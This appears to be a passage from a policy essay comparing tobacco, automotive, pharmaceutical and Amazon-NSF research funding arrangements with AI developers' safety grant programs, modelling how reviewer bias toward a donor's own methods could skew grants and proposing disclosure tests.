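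However, the board did not review everything the Council funded. Bero's *Tobacco industry manipulation of research* uses the industry's internal documents to describe a second channel, called special projects. From 1966, two years after the promise of independence, industry lawyers became directly responsible for many of the Council's funding decisions. They also helped design the research and publicise the results. The Council awarded at least $14.6 million to special projects between 1972 and 1991.

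This comes to about $730,000 a year, which was not much for the tobacco industry. In 1983 the Tobacco Institute was advertising a $111 million commitment to research. In a 1978 memo, the general counsel of the tobacco company Brown & Williamson wrote that the special projects were designed to find scientists and doctors who might testify for the industry in court or before legislators. A company that needs only a few such witnesses can find them without interfering with its ordinary grants.

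An earlier study by Bero and colleagues, *Lawyer control of the tobacco industry's external research program* (1995), concluded that scientific merit "played little role" in the industry's choice of outside projects. That conclusion is probably too sweeping for the grants that the Council's scientists rated. The study relied on documents that had leaked or reached Congress. These included memos between lawyers, which would cover the lawyers' own projects best.

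A federal judge later examined the special projects too. Her ruling, *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc* (Kessler, 2006), lists them under the heading of joint research that the companies' executives and lawyers directed. Discover's *Seven Days to Go* quotes her criticism of lawyers who told scientists what research to undertake.

### What executives funded when they chose for themselves

In 1988 three tobacco companies founded another body, the Center for Indoor Air Research, as second-hand smoke was becoming a serious threat to their business. It also had two channels. A board of scientists reviewed some projects, and the center's directors, who were tobacco executives, reviewed the rest. Researchers later sorted the projects by channel, which makes it possible to compare the two groups' choices.

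According to Bero, the center awarded $11.2 million to projects reviewed by the scientists and $4 million to projects reviewed by the executives from 1989 to 1993. Of the projects the scientists reviewed, 70 per cent were about indoor pollutants other than tobacco smoke, while almost two-thirds of those the executives reviewed were about second-hand smoke.

If the money was split between topics in the same proportions as the projects, the scientists' channel spent at most $3.4 million on second-hand smoke and the executives' channel spent about $2.7 million. The executives would then have controlled more than two-fifths of the money for the subject that mattered most to their companies, though they controlled only about a quarter of the center's grants.

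Most of the executives' projects measured how much smoke people breathed in rather than its effects on their health. Bero suggests that the companies wanted evidence for their claim that exposure was too low to cause serious disease. Data from three of these projects later appeared at government hearings on indoor air and on smoking in aircraft. A congressional subcommittee also investigated a center-funded study that witnesses had used to argue against smoking restrictions, and found that its data had been "altered and fabricated".

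The difference in topics shows that the executives and the scientists wanted different research, but it does not prove bad faith, because a company may have good reasons to study its own product. The scientists' projects may also have helped the companies, by drawing attention to other pollutants. In 1992 the center removed tobacco smoke from its mission statement. A scientist on its board could have scored every proposal fairly and still have helped the companies draw attention away from tobacco smoke.

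Checking the quality of proposals would not have solved this problem. Bero notes that industry-funded studies tend to reach conclusions that suit the sponsor, but researchers have found no consistent link between industry funding and poor methods. A study can be careful and still answer a question that the company chose because the answer was unlikely to hurt it.

Outsiders could use the same comparison to check an AI developer if it published a list of all its payments to outside researchers, including consulting contracts and grants from its legal and policy departments. Suppose the developer's open program mostly funded research on the internal workings of models, while its policy department paid for most of the studies on chatbots and teenagers. Even an excellent selection process for the open program would reveal little about how the company chose research on the more sensitive subject.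 There is no evidence that any AI developer uses a second channel in this way, but none seems to publish the list needed to check.

### Philip Morris's veto

*Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community* recounts that a 1998 legal settlement required the Council, the center and the Tobacco Institute to close. Two years later, one of the center's founders started the Philip Morris External Research Program. The campaign group Essential Action complained that the program had the center's old address and director.

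Essential Action also published part of the call for proposals as *Excerpt from Philip Morris External Research Program's Request for Applications*. Philip Morris planned to set the program's topics at a workshop with active scientists. Outside reviewers would then judge the applications, and a board of scientific advisers would recommend which to fund. A company committee would have to approve each recommended study, and one of its tasks was to make sure the studies would "serve relevant business needs".

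Philip Morris could therefore reject any project its advisers liked, but applicants could find this out in advance. Kern Wildenthal, the president of a medical school in Dallas, read the terms and stopped one of his pathologists, Adi Gazdar, from applying. He objected that the program was "for the benefit of the company and under the company's control", according to *Tobacco Company Efforts to Influence the Food and Drug Administration-Commissioned Institute of Medicine Report*.

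Gazdar was also on a committee advising the FDA about tobacco products that might be less harmful. A few months before the committee published its report, Philip Morris sent nine committee members identical letters inviting them to apply for grants. The letters were a problem even if they changed no one's opinion, because people judging the industry's products learned that a tobacco company might soon pay for their research. An AI developer would create the same problem if it invited grant applications from scientists who were advising a government on the developer's models.

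Bero reports that three of the program's six scientific advisers had previous ties to the Center for Indoor Air Research, and that most of the named outside reviewers had previous ties to the tobacco industry. These counts don't show how anyone scored a proposal. Scientists who refuse tobacco money would probably also refuse to review for a tobacco company, so Philip Morris might have ended up with many former grantees even if it had invited a wide range of people. But the panel would still have included few critics of the industry.

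The same counts would mean less in AI safety, where many critics of the developers also have past ties to them. It would be more useful to count the reviewers who currently depend on the donor for money or access to models.

AI companies' own programs most resemble the Philip Morris program in the company's veto, since OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab both kept the final say. Most private donors would want a veto, for example to avoid funding a fraud. A company that uses outside reviewers could publish how many of their recommendations it turned down. Few people would worry if it approved 29 of 30 recommended projects, but if it approved only 15, applicants would reasonably want to know why it rejected the others.

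### How far AI companies resemble tobacco companies

Tobacco companies spent decades denying that anyone had proved their products harmful. According to the US Department of Justice, the Tobacco Institute asked in a 1977 pamphlet whether the Surgeon General had established that smoking causes cancer, and answered "No". AI developers, by contrast, often say publicly that their models could be dangerous, and some helped pay for SecureBio's test of whether models could assist with dangerous virus research.

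AI developers also have more to gain from bad news than tobacco companies did. If a study finds that a model gives useful advice on making a weapon, the developer can retrain the model or add a safeguard, and may be glad to have learned of the problem before a criminal did. A tobacco company that learned that cigarettes caused cancer could not fix its product so easily. So it would be a mistake to assume that AI companies fund safety research for the same reasons that tobacco companies funded research on smoking.

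The comparison with tobacco companies is closer when a developer disputes the harm being studied, especially in court. OpenAI was in this position when it chose among proposals on AI and mental health. Its lawyers would have had an ordinary professional reason to care which studies it funded, just as the tobacco companies' lawyers did. There is no sign that they took part in the selection. A company could prevent the problem by letting its lawyers check contracts and legal risks only after reviewers had ranked the proposals, and by requiring the lawyers to give a written reason for stopping any project.

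It is also hard to learn much from the AI companies' public record. The tobacco industry's special projects are known mainly because whistleblowers and lawsuits exposed its internal documents, and Bero points out that most industries have never had to release theirs. An outsider who looked at the Council's scientific advisers in 1980 could have thought the program was sound. A respectable panel at an AI company is therefore only weak evidence that the whole system is fair, though the lack of internal documents isn't evidence of misconduct either.

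### The Health Effects Institute

Car and engine makers have shared the cost of research with the agency that regulates them. The Health Effects Institute in Boston, founded in 1980, studies the effects of air pollution. Its first chair was Archibald Cox, the former Watergate prosecutor. The institute typically gets half of its core funding from the world's vehicle makers and half from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), according to the encyclopedia article *Health Effects Institute*.

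The carmakers and the EPA both have some influence over who runs the institute. The Health Effects Institute's *Announcements* (2020) reported in August that the board had voted to add two members after both the industry sponsors and the EPA had approved them. A candidate who seemed either too friendly or too hostile to the carmakers would presumably have had trouble getting both approvals. This arrangement may exclude some outspoken people who would have been good at the job, but it should also produce a board that both sides can tolerate.

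The Health Effects Institute's Research Committee selects and oversees studies, and a separate Review Committee examines the results. The board appoints the Review Committee's members for up to two four-year terms, according to the institute's *HEI Review Committee welcomes two new members*. The committee publishes its own commentary with each study, so readers can see the reviewers' doubts as well as the researchers' conclusions. Its recent members have included professors at George Washington University, the University of Michigan and the University of Southern California. A vehicle company can therefore help choose the board, but its employees do not score proposals or decide how to interpret the findings.

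The institute's best-known test was a dispute over fine particles, which come from exhaust and other sources. Two large American studies in the 1990s had linked these particles to early death, and the EPA relied on them when it tightened its air quality standards in 1997. Industry groups demanded the underlying data, but the researchers had promised participants confidentiality. The institute arranged for an independent team to examine the data and repeat the analysis. In 2000 the team reported that it had largely reproduced the original results, and the EPA continued to use them.

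Vehicle makers and the EPA had each paid half of the institute's budget and approved its board. This made it hard for industry groups to dismiss this reanalysis as the work of a hostile regulator, and for the EPA and health campaigners to dismiss the institute as an industry front. Both sides also knew that a new team had seen the original data. It is hard to tell which of these facts mattered most. The new team's review might have been enough by itself, and a funder can arrange for independent checks of important findings whoever pays for them.

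Sharing the cost with a public agency works less well if the agency's leaders start to share the industry's views. In March 2026 the EPA's administrator filled the vacant seats on a separate panel that advises the agency on air quality rules. He chose two industry representatives and none of the academic researchers who usually make up most of the panel, according to *Zeldin skips over academics for influential EPA advisory panel* (Reilly and Guillén, 2026). These appointments did not affect the institute's committees. But if the EPA applied the same preferences when it approved the institute's board members, the carmakers' opponents would lose much of their protection. Fixed terms would delay that loss, because existing members could stay until their terms ended.

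AI developers could copy much of this structure at little cost. If a government paid half of a $10 million annual budget and five developers split the rest equally, each developer would pay $1 million a year, the amount OpenAI's nonprofit gave to the AI Safety Fund in 2024. The government and the developers would both have to approve the board, which would appoint the scientists who chose the projects. Unlike Meridian, which depended on donors who had not promised to give again, the new body would have a regular budget from funders with opposing interests.

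The Alignment Project is the nearest existing equivalent, because governments and AI companies both contribute to it. But UK AISI, which runs it, is a research organisation and lacks the EPA's power to set limits on an industry's products. Carmakers had a strong reason to help create a referee that the EPA would trust, but AI developers have less reason to accept one if the government body involved cannot regulate them.

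Fine particles will still be in the air when a five-year study ends, but an AI developer may have replaced its models several times by then. An AI version of the institute would therefore need to make some decisions within weeks or focus on questions that apply to many generations of models. It would also depend more on the companies for access. Researchers can buy a car and measure its exhaust without asking the manufacturer, but they cannot test an unreleased model unless the developer lets them.

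### Amazon and the National Science Foundation

The closest comparison with today's AI programs is Fairness in AI, which NSF and Amazon funded together. NSF kept Amazon out of the review entirely. Nextgov's *How NSF and Amazon Are Collectively Tackling Artificial Intelligence-Based Bias* (2021) reported that each planned to contribute about $10 million over three years. In the first call, from 2019, NSF offered six to nine grants of $750,000 to $1.25 million for projects of up to three years.

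Amazon's employees could help only after NSF had chosen the researchers. They could advise a project if the researcher asked, or if NSF asked and the researcher agreed. They were not to "attempt to control or direct the research", and grantees did not have to follow their advice or use Amazon's software. NSF also told grantees not to give Amazon any information they did not intend to share widely, so they did not have to show the company an awkward result early.

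These rules still let grantees benefit somewhat from the company's expertise. An Amazon engineer could tell a grantee that a planned test would not work on a real system, and the grantee could change it. The advice would come too late to affect which projects were chosen, but a project that changed direction after a month would waste much less money than one that nobody from the company had looked at.

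NSF told applicants to write a single budget. After choosing the winners, it would tell them how NSF and Amazon would divide the cost, and they would receive an NSF grant and a separate contract or gift from Amazon. NSF did not explain in the call how the two funders would decide which winners got Amazon's money, or whether Amazon could decline to support a winner. If Amazon declined, NSF would have to pay the project's full cost or reduce its budget.

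Outsiders cannot easily check what happened. The National Science Foundation's *Notice for Fairness in Artificial Intelligence in Collaboration with Amazon* says that the agency's published award budgets include only its own share.

Several academics objected as soon as NSF announced the program, and Packt Hub collected some of their posts from March 2019. One asked what NSF gained by letting Amazon "put their thumb on this topic", and another compared the partnership and similar events to a fox guarding a henhouse. A third noted that Amazon would have no part in the selection but that the program had other requirements.

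The critics were right to look at the requirements, although NSF's rules prevented the most obvious abuse. In the 2019 call, the lead researcher needed expertise in computer science, and every project had to show "computational innovation". NSF would return a proposal without review if it lacked a section on how the applicants would build their ideas into real systems. A sociologist who wanted to study whether companies should use AI to screen job applicants at all would have needed a computer scientist to lead the project and some software to develop. NSF's computer science staff might have chosen the same rules without Amazon, since they often fund this kind of work. NSF did not say how much Amazon had contributed to the call.

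Amazon could also fund research it preferred through Amazon Research Awards, a separate program that NSF told applicants about in the same document and that also supported work on fairness. Unlike with the tobacco industry's special projects, the two programs had different names and researchers could tell which one was paying them. A company that wants its employees to choose some projects can likewise do so through a separate, openly identified program, and leave the selection for its joint program to others.

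By 2022, Amazon Science was promoting 13 new projects in the program, which it said NSF had selected. The program therefore shows that a large AI company can be willing to pay for research without choosing the researchers. It is weaker evidence that the projects were better or more critical than the ones Amazon would have picked, because nobody seems to have compared them.

NSF's process might be slow for an AI safety program. NSF aimed to answer applicants within six months, which is a long time in research on models that change quickly. However, the second round of the AI Safety Fund took longer than that.

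### Novartis at Berkeley

In 1998 the University of California, Berkeley, gave the Swiss company Novartis a minority of the votes on how to spend the company's money. The university had opened an auction that April to find a partner for plant genetics research, and Novartis was the finalist, according to Eaton (2004), in *Novartis*. In November they agreed that Novartis would pay $5 million a year for five years. The deal covered the whole department of plant and microbial biology, California Healthline's *NOVARTIS* reported. All but two of the department's members signed up, and neither of those two did laboratory research, according to IATP's *The Contract & The Code*.

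A committee of three Berkeley professors and two Novartis employees divided the research money. The professors could outvote the company if they agreed, but Novartis needed only one professor's support to win a vote. The university's majority was also not fully independent of Novartis, because the professors knew their department would have to find $5 million a year elsewhere if the company did not renew the agreement.

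Novartis also got the first right to negotiate licences for 30 to 40 per cent of the department's discoveries, although Berkeley would own the patents and collect royalties, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Spotlight*. It could also review the work of graduate students and junior researchers before they published it. Kreeger's *University Bargains with Students' Rights* reports that the university had not consulted the students about this and that many were angry. But many also said that Novartis had not interfered with their publications or slowed their work.

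Berkeley later paid for an outside evaluation by a team from Michigan State University. According to a press report that CropChoice reposted, the team called the agreement an "intriguing experiment" but saw "little rationale for repeating the approach". One of its main concerns was the treatment of Ignacio Chapela, a Berkeley scientist who had publicly criticised the deal. The university denied him tenure in 2003, then granted it in 2005. The evaluators took no position on whether he deserved tenure, but they had "little doubt" that the relationship with Novartis had been a factor in the denial.

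The most serious problem the evaluators described therefore arose outside the committee that chose the projects. University administrators had their own reasons to protect a large and prestigious agreement, and some had influence over Chapela's career, so Novartis did not have to vote against him or ask anyone to punish him. In *Diluting Public Patrimony or Inventive Response to Increasing Knowledge Asymmetries*, La Porte had already tried to explain to a workshop how research partnerships affect the rest of a university. He was a political scientist at Berkeley, so he was writing about his own employer.

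This is less likely to happen with the grants that AI developers usually give. The $950,000 that OpenAI's nonprofit gave to Carnegie Mellon was less than a fifth of what Novartis paid Berkeley each year, and a grant for a single project rarely supports a whole department. A university president would have little reason to protect such a grant at the expense of a professor who criticised OpenAI. The president might act differently if a developer paid for most of the AI department's computing power, even if outside reviewers had chosen every project. The university could reduce the risk by keeping anyone who had negotiated with the company out of decisions about the jobs of the company's critics.

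## Whether developer-funded programs favour the donor's own methods

Researchers could work out what tobacco executives wanted from the Center for Indoor Air Research by comparing the projects executives chose with those scientists chose. AI developers have published nothing that allows such a comparison. Outsiders can tell from the calls for proposals and some lists of winners that developers often ask for research like their own, but not whether company reviewers then score that research higher than it deserves.

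Method match is the degree to which a proposal uses research methods that the donor's own staff use and publish. For example, OpenAI has trained a strong model on a weaker model's answers to study how weak supervisors might control strong AI systems. A proposal to repeat this with medical questions would closely match OpenAI's method. A proposal to study how managers control experts who know more than they do would address the same problem but would not match OpenAI's method.

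### Four explanations for a matching list

A donor's grants can resemble its own research for four reasons. The donor may ask for its own methods in its call for proposals. Researchers who already like those methods may be more likely to apply. Reviewers may score proposals that use them higher than equally good ones that use other methods. Or the methods may be better, so that any competent panel would fund many proposals that use them.

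Only the extra points that reviewers give the company's methods count as reviewer bias. Each cause needs a different remedy. Replacing Ruth, the invented company reviewer, with an outsider would not widen a narrow call for proposals or a narrow pool of applicants. If the company's methods really are better, replacing her could make the program worse.

A company's researchers can test ideas on models that outsiders cannot access, which gives some support to the claim that its methods are better. But Jan Leike, OpenAI's head of alignment, did not think the matter was settled. In AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), a podcast interview from five months before the Fast Grants, he called alignment "still so vague and confusing" and said that experts disagreed a lot about the most promising directions. With that much disagreement, a panel drawn from one team will probably prefer its own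 side's ideas, and nobody can yet prove the panel wrong.

### The calls beside the donors' research

OpenAI published the Superalignment team's first paper on the day it announced the Fast Grants. The team had used a model about as capable as GPT-2 to supervise the training of GPT-4, a much stronger model. On language tasks, the resulting model usually outperformed its supervisor, performing somewhere between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. The technique did not yet work on the human preference data OpenAI used for ChatGPT.

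OpenAI advertised the $10 million program in its summary of *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023) and said it was "especially excited" to support research related to the paper's method. It also released its code so that others could start experiments immediately. Four of the summary's eight authors (Burns, Leike, Aschenbrenner and Izmailov) were also among the 18 contributors to the grant announcement.

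Some of the money may have been meant for this method from the start. In a talk on the method five days earlier, Collin Burns had mentioned more than $2 million in prizes, probably for work on it. According to a note on the transcript of Burns's *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), that money went into the Fast Grants instead, where it made up about a fifth of the fund.

The call's other topics also resembled the team's plans. In an online discussion of the team's launch, *Introducing Superalignment*, a member of the team, apparently Leike, expected scalable oversight to "do a lot of the heavy lifting". He listed generalization, automated interpretability, and adversarial training and testing as other core pieces. OpenAI put generalization, interpretability and scalable oversight at the top of its call and adversarial robustness further down. The call also listed honesty, one of Burns's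 research interests according to the speakers' profiles for Burns and Izmailov's *Weak to Strong Generalization* (2024). OpenAI researchers continued to work on oversight after the call closed, and in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024) they thanked Leike and Sutskever for "their vision of superalignment".

The Fast Grants would therefore probably have matched OpenAI's research even if outside reviewers had scored every application. A newcomer with nine weeks to write a proposal would naturally start with the named topics and the free code, even though OpenAI welcomed "many other research directions" and OpenAI's Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote at the launch that the field needed "new approaches". An economist might have decided not to apply after reading on the program's front page that OpenAI considered alignment "a solvable machine learning problem".

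The AI Safety Fund's donors had less influence on its reading lists. The fund recommended nine works in its biosecurity call, including one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. It recommended seven in its call on AI agents, including one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Anthropic's study of scalable oversight was on both lists. Five of the 16 entries, or 31 per cent, thus came from donors.

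It is hard to say whether 31 per cent is too much, since these companies do much of the research on their own models. But the lists could have affected applicants' scores as well as their topics. The fund told applicants to cover existing research and explain how it related to their projects, and the easiest way to do that was to build on a paper the fund had recommended. This could also have helped applicants who were not close to the donors. For example, Apollo Research, an independent organisation, had a paper on the biosecurity list and later won a grant.

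Fit with the funders' interests is an official criterion in the multi-agent call. The Cooperative AI Foundation describes the three papers that inspired the call. Google DeepMind's paper is about the dangers of very capable AI emerging from a network of specialised systems instead of a single model. ARIA's paper argues for infrastructure that would let agents make secure contracts with one another, and the foundation's own paper covers failures that arise only when agents interact, such as collusion. Reviewers are to ask whether a proposal will "clearly engage with the intention behind the scientific questions and objectives" in the agenda that resulted from these papers.

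This criterion rewards a shared subject more than a shared method. A historian of medieval trade could address how strangers enforce contracts, using methods that no AI company uses. But the criterion also makes bias harder to identify. Ruth is following the published rules if she gives a proposal one extra point for fitting the agenda. Three extra points may be too many, but outsiders can't tell because the funders have published no weights.

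One direction Thinking Machines Lab suggests is training models further so that they improve more at defending computers than at attacking them. Its grants are credits for its own training platform, so a close match between the winners' methods and its own would not be surprising, whoever reviewed the applications.

### Classifying the AI Safety Fund's 11 grants

The titles of the grants that the Frontier Model Forum announced in December 2025 allow a rough count of matches. A count needs a rule that someone else could apply. Suppose a grant matches if its title indicates one of three methods on which a donor's staff had published by 31 January 2025, when the last call closed:

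- testing what a model can do in a dangerous field, including uplift studies, which compare people working with and without AI. OpenAI's work on biological threats was on the fund's reading list;
- automated red-teaming, for which OpenAI reported a new technique in its tax return for 2024;
- overseeing AI systems in ways that could keep working as they become more capable, as in Anthropic's study and OpenAI's work on AI critics.

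A shared subject does not count, and a grant is unclear if its title is too vague.

| Grantee | Project | Match with a donor's method |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Monitors that detect scheming by AI agents without looking inside the model | Yes, oversight |
| California Institute of Technology | Using AI to detect biological threats that mimic proteins | No |
| Institute for Decentralized AI | Decentralised oversight of networks of agents | Unclear |
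| Faculty AI | Automated red-teaming for biological risks | Yes, red-teaming |
| FAR.AI | Measuring a "safety-adversary gap" in language models | Unclear |
| FutureHouse | Benchmarks for experiments designed by AI | Yes, testing |
| Morgan State University | How well people do cybersecurity work with and without AI | Yes, testing |
| Nemesys Insights | A benchmark and an uplift study | Yes, testing |
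| SecureBio | Tests of agents on tasks that could enable large-scale harm | Yes, testing |
| University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign | Tests of the cyber risks of agents that operate computers | Yes, testing |
| University of Toronto | How sanctions regulate groups of AI agents | No |

By this rule, seven of the 11 grants match, two do not and two are unclear. A stricter reader might exclude Apollo's monitors and FutureHouse's benchmarks, and a more generous one might include both unclear grants, so the count could reasonably range from five to nine. The count depends even more on what the grants are compared with. Google and Microsoft publish on so many subjects that nearly every grant would match if any paper by their employees counted.

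The fund's biosecurity call explains much of this result, because in four of its six topics the fund asked for tests of what models could do or help people do. These methods are also not unique to the donors. SecureBio specialises in such tests and would probably have proposed one to any funder.

The fund also asked for ways to make models forget dangerous information, safeguards that survive tampering, and systems for verifying an agent's identity, but none of the 11 titles mentions any of these. This is a weak sign that the range of projects narrowed after the call. The evaluators may have preferred tests, but it is also possible that few people proposed the other projects or that the proposals were poor. It is not publicly known whether the evaluators included any company employees.

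### A shared fund with a different result

The Alignment Project took money from Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft and still funded a wide range of methods. According to UK AISI, its 60 grants cover mathematics, learning theory, economics and cognitive science, among other fields. OpenAI also mentions cryptography and game theory. Much of this work is very different from training one language model to supervise another.

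This is good evidence that researchers with unfamiliar methods exist and can write proposals that satisfy expert reviewers. A company that funded only its own kind of research could not easily claim that nobody had proposed anything else. The evidence about company reviewers is weaker, because UK AISI invited these fields from the start and drew up the shortlist itself, so the donors' employees may have had little influence on the selection. A fair comparison would also need to check how closely the 60 projects match the methods of UK AISI's researchers, who could have their own preferences.

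### How a small bonus changes the winners

A simple model shows how much reviewer bias could matter. Give each proposal a score:

score = quality + *b* × match

Match is 1 if the proposal uses the donor's methods and 0 if it doesn't, and *b* is the bonus that biased reviewers add. Quality follows a normal distribution with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Suppose 40 per cent of proposals match, matching proposals are neither better nor worse than the rest, and the program funds the top 10 per cent.

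Without a bonus, matching proposals win 40 per cent of the grants. Now let *b* be 0.5, half a standard deviation. On a ten-point scale where the quality of proposals has a standard deviation of 1.5, this would be three-quarters of a point. The lowest winning score, *t*, has to satisfy

0.4 × P(*Z* > *t* − 0.5) + 0.6 × P(*Z* > *t*) = 0.1

where *Z* is a standard normal variable. The solution is about 1.52. An ordinary proposal therefore needs a quality of 1.52 to win, but a matching one needs only 1.02. About 15.4 per cent of matching proposals reach their bar, and 6.4 per cent of the others reach theirs. Matching proposals now take about 61 per cent of the grants.

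| Bonus *b* | Matching share of grants | Chance for a matching proposal | Chance for any other | Average quality of winners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 10% | 10% | 1.75 |
| 0.25 | 51% | 12.7% | 8.2% | 1.74 |
| 0.5 | 61% | 15.4% | 6.4% | 1.70 |
| 1 | 80% | 20.1% | 3.3% | 1.56 |

The last column may be the most worrying. With a bonus of 0.5, researchers who use other methods lose more than a third of their chances, but the average quality of the winners falls only from 1.75 to 1.70. A manager who read the winning proposals would have little reason to suspect a problem, because the program would have replaced some excellent proposals with others that were nearly as good.

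The effect is smaller when a program is less selective. If the program funded half of all proposals instead of a tenth, the same bonus would raise the matching share only to 49 per cent. Bias therefore distorts selection most at a stage where reviewers reject nearly all applicants. In the Alignment Project, that stage was the first cut, which reduced more than 800 applications to 101.

Real reviewers also make random mistakes, which spread the scores out and make a given bonus less important. The 40 per cent is an assumption, since none of these programs has published the share of matching proposals among its applicants.

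### Why 11 grants cannot reveal the bias

In the model, matching proposals can win the same share of grants without any bias. They would also win 61 per cent if they were on average half a standard deviation better than the others, or if they were no better but made up 61 per cent of submissions. An outsider who saw only the winners could not tell whether the cause was bias, better proposals or the mix of submissions.

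Chance also makes favouritism hard to detect when there are so few grants. If 40 per cent of the AI Safety Fund's applicants used matching methods and its evaluators were perfectly fair, the number of matching grants out of 11 would follow a binomial distribution, and seven or more would match about 10 per cent of the time. With a bonus of 0.5 for matching applications, this would happen about 57 per cent of the time.

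Seven matches would therefore be some evidence of bias if the 40 per cent figure were right. Researchers usually want a result that chance would produce less than 5 per cent of the time, which here means at least eight matches. A program with this much bias would reach eight only about a third of the time, so the test would usually fail to detect it. Detecting the bias four times out of five would take about 32 grants, even if outsiders knew the exact share of matching applicants.

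The range in the classification also matters. If 40 per cent of applicants matched, five matches out of 11 would be unremarkable, but fair evaluators would produce nine or more less than 1 per cent of the time. Given what the fund asked for, however, the true share of matching applicants may well have been 60 or 70 per cent, in which case a fair process would produce about seven matches.

### What the programs disclose

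| Program | Number of applications | Winners | Criteria | Reviewers' names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment Fast Grants | No | Some organisations and amounts, through a tax return | General advice only | No |
| AI Safety Fund, second round | "Over 100" | All 11, with titles | Eight, without weights | No |
| Alignment Project | More than 800, with 101 shortlisted | All 60 | Five for the first cut | No |
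| Multi-agent safety call | Not yet | Not yet announced | Eight, without weights | No |
| Thinking Machines Lab's safety grants | No | Apparently not published | Four, without weights | No |

None of these programs has released its scores or described the proposals it rejected. The Alignment Project has disclosed the most. If UK AISI also published the methods proposed by the other 740 or so applicants, the project's 60 winners would be enough for a useful comparison of how often funded and rejected proposals use a donor's own methods.

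The Fast Grants are the hardest to study because their titles are missing. The 2024 return of OpenAI's nonprofit lists 14 grants to 13 organisations, worth $4.9 million in total, and gives the purpose of each as "Superalignment Research Grant". The University of California, Berkeley, where Burns had been a doctoral student, received one of the two largest. This is weak evidence of favouritism, since Berkeley is among the strongest universities in AI. According to the return, the nonprofit gave no grants to members of its selection committee or their families, but this rules out only the most direct conflicts of interest with applicants.

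Outsiders can recover some of the missing information from funding acknowledgements in research papers. In *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024), for example, one author acknowledges an OpenAI Superalignment grant alongside support from Stanford. Governance was not among the topics OpenAI named, so the grantee could have been working well outside the company's methods, or the grant may have been for something else, since researchers often list all their funding in every paper. A search of acknowledgements would also miss projects that failed.

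The people involved have said little about whether reviewers favour their own company's methods. OpenAI has said it wants independent ideas, but that does not show how its employees scored any particular proposal. No grantee or rejected applicant seems to have given a detailed public account of how company reviewers treated an unfamiliar method. Their silence is weak evidence of fair treatment, because applicants rarely learn why they were rejected and may want to apply again.

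### Tests that would settle the question

A program could start by publishing how many proposals matching the donor's methods it funded and rejected, and the same two numbers for all other proposals. This would not identify any rejected applicant. For example, if the AI Safety Fund had received 110 proposals and funded seven of the 44 that matched and four of the other 66, matching applicants would have had a 16 per cent chance of funding and the others 6 per cent. Neither the call for proposals nor the mix of applicants would explain that gap.

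Someone who did not know the proposals' scores would have to decide which ones matched the donor's methods, using a list written before the applications arrived. The donor's own staff could supply that list. *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions*, written by members of Anthropic's Alignment Science team, describes problems and research directions they thought important, with a view to what AI developers would find useful. Its list is not meant to be complete, but an outsider could check each proposal against it in a few minutes.

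The four numbers would not show whether matching proposals had won because they were better. To find out, company employees and outsiders could score the same proposals independently. Subtracting the outsiders' score from the employees' would cancel out a proposal's quality, which is the same for both groups. Suppose both groups give non-matching proposals an average of 6.0, but on matching proposals the employees average 7.1 and the outsiders 6.5. The employees have then added 0.6 points for the match beyond whatever the outsiders added.

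Even this result could arise either because the employees are biased or because they know from unpublished work that the method is better than outsiders think. The outsiders may also share the company's preferences, especially in a small field, and the comparison would then underestimate the bias. It would be best to include some reviewers from neighbouring fields.

Finding outside reviewers is difficult, but probably not prohibitively so. Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, estimates that perhaps 30 to 60 people in the world work as AI safety grantmakers, and they already direct hundreds of millions of dollars a year. But reviewers do not have to be professional grantmakers, and UK AISI found more than 150 outside reviewers for one of its earlier programs.

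Random assignment would need less reading. A program could send a random half of its proposals to employees and the rest to outsiders, then compare how each group treated proposals that match the donor's own methods. It should compare scores as well as winners, because every rejected proposal has a score too. If outsiders gave 40 per cent of their grants to matching proposals and employees gave 61 per cent, it would take about 160 grants to detect the difference reliably, more than any of these programs has announced. With scores from 800 applications, a program would have a good chance of detecting a bonus of half a standard deviation in employees' scores for matching proposals.

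The winners' later work could help to show whether matching proposals won because of bias or because they were better. In the model with a bonus of 0.5, matching winners have an average quality of 1.54, while the other winners, who needed higher quality to win, average 1.96. If matching proposals had won because they were better, their winners would average 2.04, slightly above the others. So a program whose matching grantees did clearly worse over several years would have reason to suspect its reviewers of bias.

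For this test, the program would need a measure of quality that did not itself favour the donor's methods. Citations might favour them, so independent experts could instead read the papers several years later, without knowing who had paid for them, and judge which had proved useful.
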